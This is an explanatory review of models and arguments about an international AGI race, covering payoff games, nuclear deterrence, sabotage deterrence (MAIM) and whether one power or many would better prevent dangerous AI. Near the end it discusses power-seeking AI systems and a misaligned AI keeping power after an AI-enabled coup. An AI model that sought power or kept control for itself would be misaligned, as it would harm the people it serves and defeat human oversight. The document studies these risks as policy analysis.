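A government may be deciding only whether to reduce its safety effort, rather than by how much. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each either hold back or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both also lose c because of the danger this creates. Each has an even chance of being first if both make the same choice, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

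Suppose being first is worth 10 (A), not being first is worth 2 (B), and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points (x), from 50% to 75%. Accelerating alone then adds 2 to the country's expected payoff. The outcome depends on whether the danger reduces that payoff by more than 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if the danger costs 1 | Payoffs if the danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
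| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

If the danger lowers a country's payoff by 1, the country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, though each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger lowers the payoff by 3, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back and by accelerating if its rival accelerates. This coordination game, known as a stag hunt, has two equilibria, and the countries' problem is to reach the better one. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, explains that both hunters would prefer to catch a stag together, but each would rather catch a rabbit alone than wait for a partner who has given up.

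In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game when the left side is smaller than c. A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage will see a large gap between A and B, and so a reason to race. It has less reason to race if it thinks that the benefits will soon reach whoever comes second, or that cutting corners would barely improve its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues argue that even governments that agree about the danger would need ways to verify each other's restraint.

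Racing remains an equilibrium in this model however great the danger is. Even if the danger cost 1,000, neither of two accelerating countries would have a reason to stop alone. This follows from the assumption that one country's acceleration creates the whole danger, so the other adds nothing by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 2 to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

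In a repeated version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. If one country accelerates, the other can now punish it by accelerating in every later round. This threat can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as AGI is likely to be many rounds away and the countries earn more in the meantime if both hold back than if both race. The second condition is hard to meet, because faster AI progress usually brings in more money.

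Those short-term returns can also undermine restraint when the harm from the danger is set at 3. Suppose each country has to choose one pace and keep it until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country is better off accelerating alone once its return per round is about 0.11 higher than from holding back. If the chance is 50%, the return has to be 1 higher. So when both countries believe that the danger outweighs the prize, restraint becomes easier to sustain as AGI gets closer, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it becomes harder.

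### From sabotage to cooperation

Root lets the United States and China harm each other directly, in a series of games that adds one complication at a time. In the simplest game, each country chooses once. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like RAND's game when the harm from danger is low.

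Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough would make possible and that could upset the military balance. In this version, a country that falls behind risks its security as well as its growth. In later versions, the countries meet repeatedly and can launch pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the rivalry less stable.

Repetition therefore makes matters worse in Root's sequence, but it can help in the model of Abraham and colleagues. The wonder weapons may explain the difference. The threat of punishment in later rounds deters a country only if its victim can still retaliate. A weapon that disarmed the victim would remove that threat, as would a successful first strike.

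The last version adds dangers that build up over time and that both countries share, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation, which would reduce the number of actors able to build dangerous AI. This cooperation would not necessarily make the United States and China more careful with their own AI. If the danger builds up slowly, they might begin to cooperate only after years of sabotage.

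### Large leads, close races and crowded fields

A large lead makes the leader more careful in most of these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader chooses full safety once its lead is at least as large as its enmity toward the other teams, because it can then take every precaution and still win.

The laggard in a race may be less careful than the frontrunner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has the most to lose from a catastrophe, while the laggard races because the frontrunner's pause gives it a small chance to overtake. By contrast, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*,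 an earlier model of risky technology races, weak or moderately hostile laggards do not use the risky technology unless they catch up. A large lead therefore makes the world safe only if the laggard is unable or unwilling to gamble, or the frontrunner can stop it.

A close race gives both sides the most to gain by skimping on safety. Roussel and colleagues find that when neither country has much of a lead, the only equilibrium may be for both to race, even if they expect it to end badly. But two close rivals will both pause if they think losing control would be harmful enough. If they expect somewhat less harm, they face a coordination game like RAND's. Uncertainty about who would win also makes a pause more attractive.

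Some rivals could end a race by agreeing to a trade. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the pact can hold depends on how far ahead the leader is.

In most models, adding competitors to a crowded field increases the danger, as Armstrong and colleagues found. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms in a large enough market race for AGI even when each expects to be worse off if it achieves it. It also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of those resources from safety to speed.

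*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explains why companies have less reason to slow down when there are more of them. A catastrophe would hurt every company, but each counts only its own share of the harm when it decides how fast to go, and that share shrinks as the number of companies grows. Each also hopes to win the commercial prize by arriving early. Gan calibrates the model to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each used for research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

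Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model does not support either number. The model contributes the comparison with the common rule. That comparison also assumes that safety research progresses steadily during the extra months. When only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

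In Gan's model, if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the extra danger its own research created, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is a surprising argument for diffusion. But the model covers misaligned AI rather than misuse, and open publication could make misuse easier. Gan also points out that real companies publish late, keep some findings private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading the rest.

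### Who plays, what they want and when the race ends

The RAND models treat each country as a single player, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go. A government that cannot control its companies cannot carry out the restraint it chooses in the model. The companies' interests also differ from the country's. In Gan's model, companies ignore the harm that a catastrophe would do to anyone outside the industry, so even a rule that suited all of them could be too lax for the public. But a government can tax, regulate or merge companies, which changes the payoffs that drive them to race.

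RAND's model of acceleration also assumes that both countries agree on the payoffs. Suppose one country rates the harm from the danger at 3 and the other rates it at 1. The less worried country will accelerate whatever its rival does. If the more worried country knows this, it will accelerate too. Cooperation therefore requires both governments to believe that the danger is serious, and each to believe that the other thinks so. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that concern about losing control of AI is growing. Public concern is only indirect evidence of what governments believe, and two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

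The payoffs also leave out one of the three dangers of AI, that the winner uses obedient AI to seize power. Armstrong and colleagues count any AI that works as intended as a success for the team that built it, so this outcome would count as a safe win. The losing teams might expect it, which would appear in the model as high enmity, but people outside the race have no payoff at all. A low risk of disaster in these models is therefore weak evidence that the risk of dictatorship is low.

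Most of the models also assume that the race ends when one side wins the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the loser's tests cause a disaster too. This makes the race more dangerous, because each country gets less of the benefit from its own precautions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose their speed at every moment and earn more as their AI improves, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could happen that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they might either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain each other without a treaty or a regulator.

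This restraint affects who holds power as well as how safe the race is. In the cautious equilibrium, a leading firm pauses once it is far enough beyond what safety research can support, while the follower keeps racing and may catch up. The conditions that make the leader careful therefore also make a single winner less likely. The equilibrium is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems, because the longer a firm can keep its progress secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond.

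## Arguments from military strategy and nuclear history

Most of the games above treat AGI as a prize that one side wins, but the losers would include states with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them. To overrule the whole world, the leader in AI would have to overrule the other nuclear states before they caught up, and without provoking them to attack first.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that attacking first would be suicidal as long as both rivals have this ability. The United States is about 15 times richer than Russia, but its wealth does not remove the threat of retaliation, so it cannot force Russia to give way on what Russia cares about most.

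### How AI could break nuclear deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to remove the limit. His 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

The hardest nuclear weapons to destroy are the ones an attacker cannot find, mainly those on submarines and road-mobile launchers. AI could locate them by combining readings from huge numbers of sensors. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post, argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to build such detection systems at scale, along with more accurate missiles. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) reports that Aschenbrenner imagines billions of tiny drones disabling the weapons once sensors have found them.

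Missile defence would become more useful after such an attack. No existing system could stop a full Russian strike, but one that could stop a dozen missiles might be enough if only a dozen were left. Cyberattacks could also block launch orders or disable the weapons.

All of this takes hardware, which the leader would have to produce before its rivals could respond. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply so quickly that the leader would dominate production as well as technology, through the kind of accelerating growth Davidson describes.

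The speed of these changes matters as much as the weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, points out that past weapons improved slowly enough for rivals to protect their forces. It gives the hypothetical example of the United States having a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces, and the Soviet Union to strike before it was too late. AI could open a similar gap by delivering decades of progress in a few years. A single winner would then be likely if one state got far enough ahead and was willing to use its advantage.

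### Fearon's case for deterrence

James Fearon, a political scientist, reaches the opposite conclusion in one of the papers that RAND and Perry World House commissioned on the AGI race. He argues that explosive growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons changed politics, in his view, because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it very hard to invade. The United States is far richer and has thousands more warheads, yet it has not even stopped North Korea's nuclear programme.

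Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons existed to a wrestling match, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. A strong wrestler can win without caring much about the result. In the auction, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this situation, a leader would need either a near-perfect missile defence or a first strike that reliably disarmed its rival. Such a strike involves thousands of steps that have to work together, and nobody can rehearse it. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it has about a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. Even at 99.9%, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives and destroys a city. The attacker would also have to know that the true figure was 99.9%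 and not 95%, and Fearon doubts that AGI could work this out without real tests.

The defender can make the problem harder, often by simple means. It can deploy decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, and choose its plans at random, so that no computer could predict them. If AI made the oceans transparent, Russia could move submarines into Lake Baikal, where enemy forces could not hunt them. If missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are primitive by modern standards, so a country can keep them working without advanced AI.

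Fearon is less confident about the short run. A country that could disable its rival's military communications while fixing every flaw in its own might gain a large advantage in conventional war until the rival adapted. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore partly about timing, because a countermeasure that takes five years to build would not stop a strike that becomes possible in two. Decoys and better-protected communications should usually take less time to deploy than a worldwide network of ocean sensors. This favours Fearon's view, but only if the defender notices the danger and acts on it.

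Fearon also warns against imagining that AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect anyone from such an AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is true, but it gives no reason to think a disarming strike would succeed.

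Deterrence could survive in a more dangerous form. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country afraid of losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically. It might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. These measures would make a single winner less likely, but they would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

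The leading country would still gain a lot of power if nuclear deterrence held. Nuclear states rarely threaten to use their weapons over smaller stakes, so Goldstein and Salib expect the leader to win proxy wars with its superior conventional forces. It might be able to overrule most countries, but not its nuclear rivals. The two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely force the other to stop building dangerous AI. A nuclear arsenal would not protect the leading country from a coup by people who controlled its AI, and it might not deter a misaligned AI that did not care whether cities survived.

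### How espionage shortens a lead

A leader can use its advantage only while it lasts, and theft could shorten that time. Miles Brundage, who wrote another of the RAND and Perry World House papers, thinks the leading AI companies are far from ready to keep out skilled government spies. Other states would then stay close behind the leader, limited mainly by how much computing power they had to run and adapt stolen models. This makes a single winner less likely, but it also means more states would have dangerous AI.

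However, a model stolen during an intelligence explosion would soon be out of date. Followers would have to keep stealing newer models, and they would need enough chips to use them. Espionage is therefore more likely to cancel a lead that grows slowly than one that comes from an intelligence explosion.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States has already been the sole owner of a revolutionary weapon. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 29 August 1949.

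After Japan surrendered, the nuclear monopoly gave the United States some security at low cost. The country cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947, although the Soviet Union had a much larger army in Europe. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning. Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and the blockade ended in 1949. It is hard to tell how much of the Soviet caution was due to the bomb.

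The United States could not dictate terms even while it alone had nuclear weapons. Its monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade or the communist takeovers in Eastern Europe, and it did not win Soviet support for the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first.

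Some people urged the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb. The government had practical reasons not to. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, all stored unassembled, and few aircraft could carry them. It also knew little about where the Soviet nuclear sites were. In May 1949, an American military study called the Harmon Report concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

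There were political reasons too. Americans were tired of war, and a surprise attack on a recent ally would have appalled many of them. The government also thought it had more time. In the summer of 1949, only weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

Espionage helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that key information leaked to the Soviet Union from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet scientists and factories still had to make the plutonium, and they would probably have built a bomb without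 any spies.

The United States held a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years but neither ruled the Soviet Union nor stopped it from catching up. This counts against the idea that being first is enough to dominate rivals, but it is a single case. AI might be able to design better AI and build factories, which atomic bombs could not do, so a four-year lead in AI could be worth far more. AI might also find the kind of targets that American planners could not.

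Other differences make dominance less likely today. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1946, but China and Russia do now. A thief with enough chips can run a stolen AI model almost at once, whereas making plutonium took years. A rival's AGI may also be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, but reaching AGI would leave no comparable sign.

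### The Manhattan Trap

A government that expects to lose the race might attack before anyone wins it. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions commonly used to justify racing: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to carry a serious risk of war.

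They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence brought a sudden leap in military power and defeated nuclear deterrence. A rival would see a project to build such a system as a threat to its survival. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this risk under any of three conditions, none of which helps the case for racing. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the state would have no reason to race. Second, it might hide how close it was to superintelligence, but rivals could monitor its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers. Third, its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that nobody could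 spare time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because rivals that can still steal the technology will keep up, and those that can't will have more reason to attack.

Rivals might also understand the danger but not dare to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a visible intelligence explosion could lead a government to take a similar risk. Karl Mueller, in another of the RAND and Perry World House papers, suggests that China might not want to stop the United States. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work, and try to make better use of it.

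Even so, the argument in "The Manhattan Trap" makes a single winner look less likely, because a leader would have to survive a period in which rivals had strong reasons to steal from it or attack it. The argument is strongest if superintelligence would bring sudden dominance. If it brings gradual gains, rivals have less reason to attack, but the leader also has less chance of ruling them.

Katzke and Futerman use a numerical example to show why a government might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. Suppose it also considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with national survival would then build it. If inspections cut the 20% to below 10%, the same government would do better to hold back, so the inspections would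 not have to be perfect.

Experts disagree about whether such inspections are possible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for RAND and Perry World House, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, and that AI is so closely tied to the rest of the economy that inspectors would see military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman apply an earlier framework by Vaynman and Volpe to superintelligence and are more hopeful about inspections. They expect that a superintelligence project would need unusually large data centres, which would stand out, and would stay separate from the economy until it succeeded. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

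Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by using distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. States and companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to lucrative markets. A cartel could divide power among its members while giving them considerable control over everyone else.

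### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think this threat could keep the peace. According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, so the state would act before the project was finished. It might covertly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, destroy the data centres. Their wider strategy also includes keeping dangerous technology away from terrorists and remaining competitive in AI.

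If MAIM worked, it would reduce both the chance of a single winner and the chance that anyone built superintelligence in a hurry. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, doubts it would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a conflict. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might also be able to block their attack.

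Mazarr also argues that the comparison with the Cold War is misleading. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, which removed the reason to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

Some of these objections have replies. Sabotage could delay a project by corrupting one important training run, which would carry much less risk of war than hundreds of air strikes. Progress may also be easier to detect than Mazarr suggests. Large data centres are visible from space, and if companies cannot keep out government spies, as Brundage thinks, those spies can report on progress as well as steal models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI that improves itself with little human involvement, which is a more specific red line than superintelligence.

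These replies show that sabotage is possible, but governments might still not know when to use it. AI takes over research gradually, so two governments could disagree about whether a project had advanced far enough to justify sabotage. Brundage doubts that outside observers could tell whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work. An intelligence explosion based on better software could also happen on chips that a company already owned, with no new buildings for a satellite to photograph.

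Mazarr's more basic objection is that the moment MAIM is meant to prevent may never come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with the benefits often taking years to reach factories and armies. No single step would then give one country absolute power, so a single winner would be unlikely with or without MAIM. If progress were sudden instead, governments would have more reason to sabotage one another but less time to do it.

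### Surviving a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller propose preparing the United States for the possibility that it does not win the race to AGI. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. Their AGI Rideout strategy applies a similar idea to that race. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-improving AI weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, but not to slow the race.

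Mueller's paper for RAND and Perry World House describes how a country can protect its AI industry by hiding its facilities, strengthening them, or spreading the work over enough sites, including some in allied countries, that the industry could survive the loss of any one. Such protection has an advantage over threatening to retaliate, because the country may never learn who was behind a cyberattack or sabotage. But the country has to pay for most of the protection in advance, tighter security can slow its research, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed.

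Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, also puts resilience first. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI abroad, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure against rival states, terrorists and runaway AI.

If several powers could withstand a rival's lead, a single winner would be less likely, and each would have less reason to race or attack. This depends on defences improving as fast as the leader's weapons, and Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether they would. Resilience might limit the damage from dangerous AI, but it would not stop anyone from building it, and a country that was safe from its rivals could still lose control of its own AI.

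### Whether a faster race would be safer

In a paper for RAND and Perry World House, Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrived, it could help governments predict how a rival would react to moves such as sanctions or a blockade.

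Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AGI race. First, the country that starts it might lose. Second, the race might cause a war, because automated weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis and because AI is so hard to count or measure that both sides might expect to win. Third, people might lose control of AI, since racing developers would have less time for safety research and more reason to relax their precautions. Like Kreps, they think AGI might reduce misunderstandings between governments, but they do not think this justifies racing to build it.

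The disagreement depends largely on secrecy. Kreps assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, computing use and other signs. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make countries more secretive, which would remove the main benefit Kreps hopes to gain from speed. Kreps acknowledges that openness might put a country at a disadvantage if its rival stayed secretive. Her historical example is also a weak argument for speed, because the crises happened while the nuclear arms race was moving fast.

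If progress were as visible as Kreps hopes, rivals could respond to a lead before it became overwhelming, making a surprise winner less likely. A surprise win would be more likely in a fast, secret race, but Rendall and colleagues warn that the winner could be an AI that nobody controls. They are also sceptical of Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a war, and then choose caution once it was ahead.

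They prefer that the two countries work together on safety, but they think the United States could help even without an agreement. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could similarly share methods for keeping AI under control, since no government would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligence.

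## Arguments about whether one power or many would prevent dangerous AI

Once power has settled after an AGI race, either one power can overrule everyone else or several powers limit one another. Economic and military arguments bear on which outcome is more likely, but which would better prevent dangerous AI is a separate question. People have tried to answer it with thought experiments, simple probability and comparisons with how states behave today.

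The number of powers can differ from the number of AI systems. One government could run several AIs with unrelated designs and use each to check the others, while ten governments could run copies of the same stolen model. An argument that many AI systems are safer than one therefore doesn't always support dividing power among many states.

### The case for one power

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a general reason to want a power that can stop everyone else. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

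Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If bombs had been easy to make, he thinks, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. A government that banned nuclear physics could not have kept the secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have discovered it too.

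Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure that it is false.

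AI could fit this description in two ways. A model that let almost anyone design a deadly virus would resemble the easy bomb, because a few people with extreme motives would be enough to cause a disaster. Ordinary motives would be enough in a race to superintelligence, where Bostrom notes that a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

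Bostrom's remedies are much better policing to stop individuals and effective global governance to stop states. A single power could supply both. In theory, he writes, one superpower would be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. It would need only to suppress activities that almost everyone opposes and to prevent the worst failures of cooperation between states.

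A power without rivals could also take more time to study a risk before acting. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ignition, and that ten more years of study would have settled whether it would happen. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first. Without a rival, they would have had much less reason to take the risk.

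Other people hope for a single power because they expect superintelligence to create one. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences easily and stop every other AI programme. Some who hold this view hope to avoid using force. Aschenbrenner, for example, suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and stay out of their affairs.

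Supporters of the dominance doctrine assume that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues contrast this with the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to progress about as fast but think that people will lose control of it. Bostrom's superpower could forbid superintelligence before anyone had built it, but a power that became dominant by building superintelligence would have to survive the most dangerous step before it could protect anyone else. The case for one power is therefore more convincing if that power becomes dominant by agreement, or with AI that falls well short of superintelligence.

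The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes and, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom thinks the hypothesis adds a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, but he does not judge whether this reason outweighs their dangers. A power that could safely wait might also choose not to. Its leaders might want new medicines for themselves, or fear that a faction at home would build better AI first.

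### One mistake and no outside check

Some disasters come from mistakes rather than rivalry. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom finds it lucky that they got this calculation wrong and not the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He has a separate category for technologies that even well-coordinated people would use because the flaw is hidden. A world government could make this kind of mistake as easily as competing states could. If it relied on a single superintelligence and its tests missed a flaw in that system, nobody would have another AI strong enough to resist it.

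A single power could also fail politically. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group took it over, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Surveillance that prevented people from building dangerous AI could also help these rulers stay in power.

Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it works only when several independent parties give permission. He also argues that a system built with good intentions in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by taking the place of a worse one that would otherwise be built during a crisis. This is possible, but the safeguards would have to keep working after their designers had gone.

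Once outsiders cannot check a power, only internal checks remain. A coup has usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. The forum post *AI-enabled coups* describes how a small group could seize power using AI that does what they intend. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines that obey only one person. An engineer or executive could secretly train a model to be loyal to them before the army adopted it. A few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it for hacking, planning and persuasion.

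A comment on *AI-enabled coups* disputes the idea that a coup by people would make a takeover by AI less likely. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily have people supervise it at the same time. Besides risking dictatorship, a coup would therefore give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If the AI did hand the power over, that would be some evidence that its makers knew how to control it.

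Dominance also makes a coup more rewarding. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that won the AI race might not stay stable at home. Plotters who took over the government of the only power that mattered would control the whole world, whereas they would still face other powers if several remained.

### The case for many powers

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein defend the opposite view in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, and tentatively conclude that several would be safer. The "powers" in their argument are AI systems that plan strategically and seek power for themselves, not governments.

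Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, which here means sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has about a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if many survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer the second situation because they think humanity could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned, even if most were not. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions of AIs, as small states do through alliances.

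Other defenders of a multipolar future argue that it would let developers learn from failure. Engineers have made most technologies safe by building them, seeing what went wrong and trying again. If no AI is strong enough to take over, developers can study a bad one and build a better one. They might not get a second chance with a single dominant superintelligence. These defenders also compare a misaligned AI to a criminal, who can do a lot of harm but rarely brings down a society in which most people cooperate. Rival powers would have a reason to look for and publicise one another's failures.

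*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, omits two other ways to stay safe. People might decide never to build AIs that seek power, or they might learn to detect and disable them. A single human government could enforce a ban on such AIs more easily than a group of rivals could. The paper's argument therefore counts against a world with one superintelligence, but much less against a world in which one government prevents anyone from building a superintelligence.

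### One calculation with two answers

Simple probability can support either side. Suppose ten powers each build an AI system, and each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one is aligned is therefore about 65%, compared with 10% for a single system.

Now suppose developers are much better at alignment, so each system has only a 10% chance of being misaligned. By the same arithmetic, the chance that at least one of the ten is misaligned is 65%, compared with 10% if there is only one.

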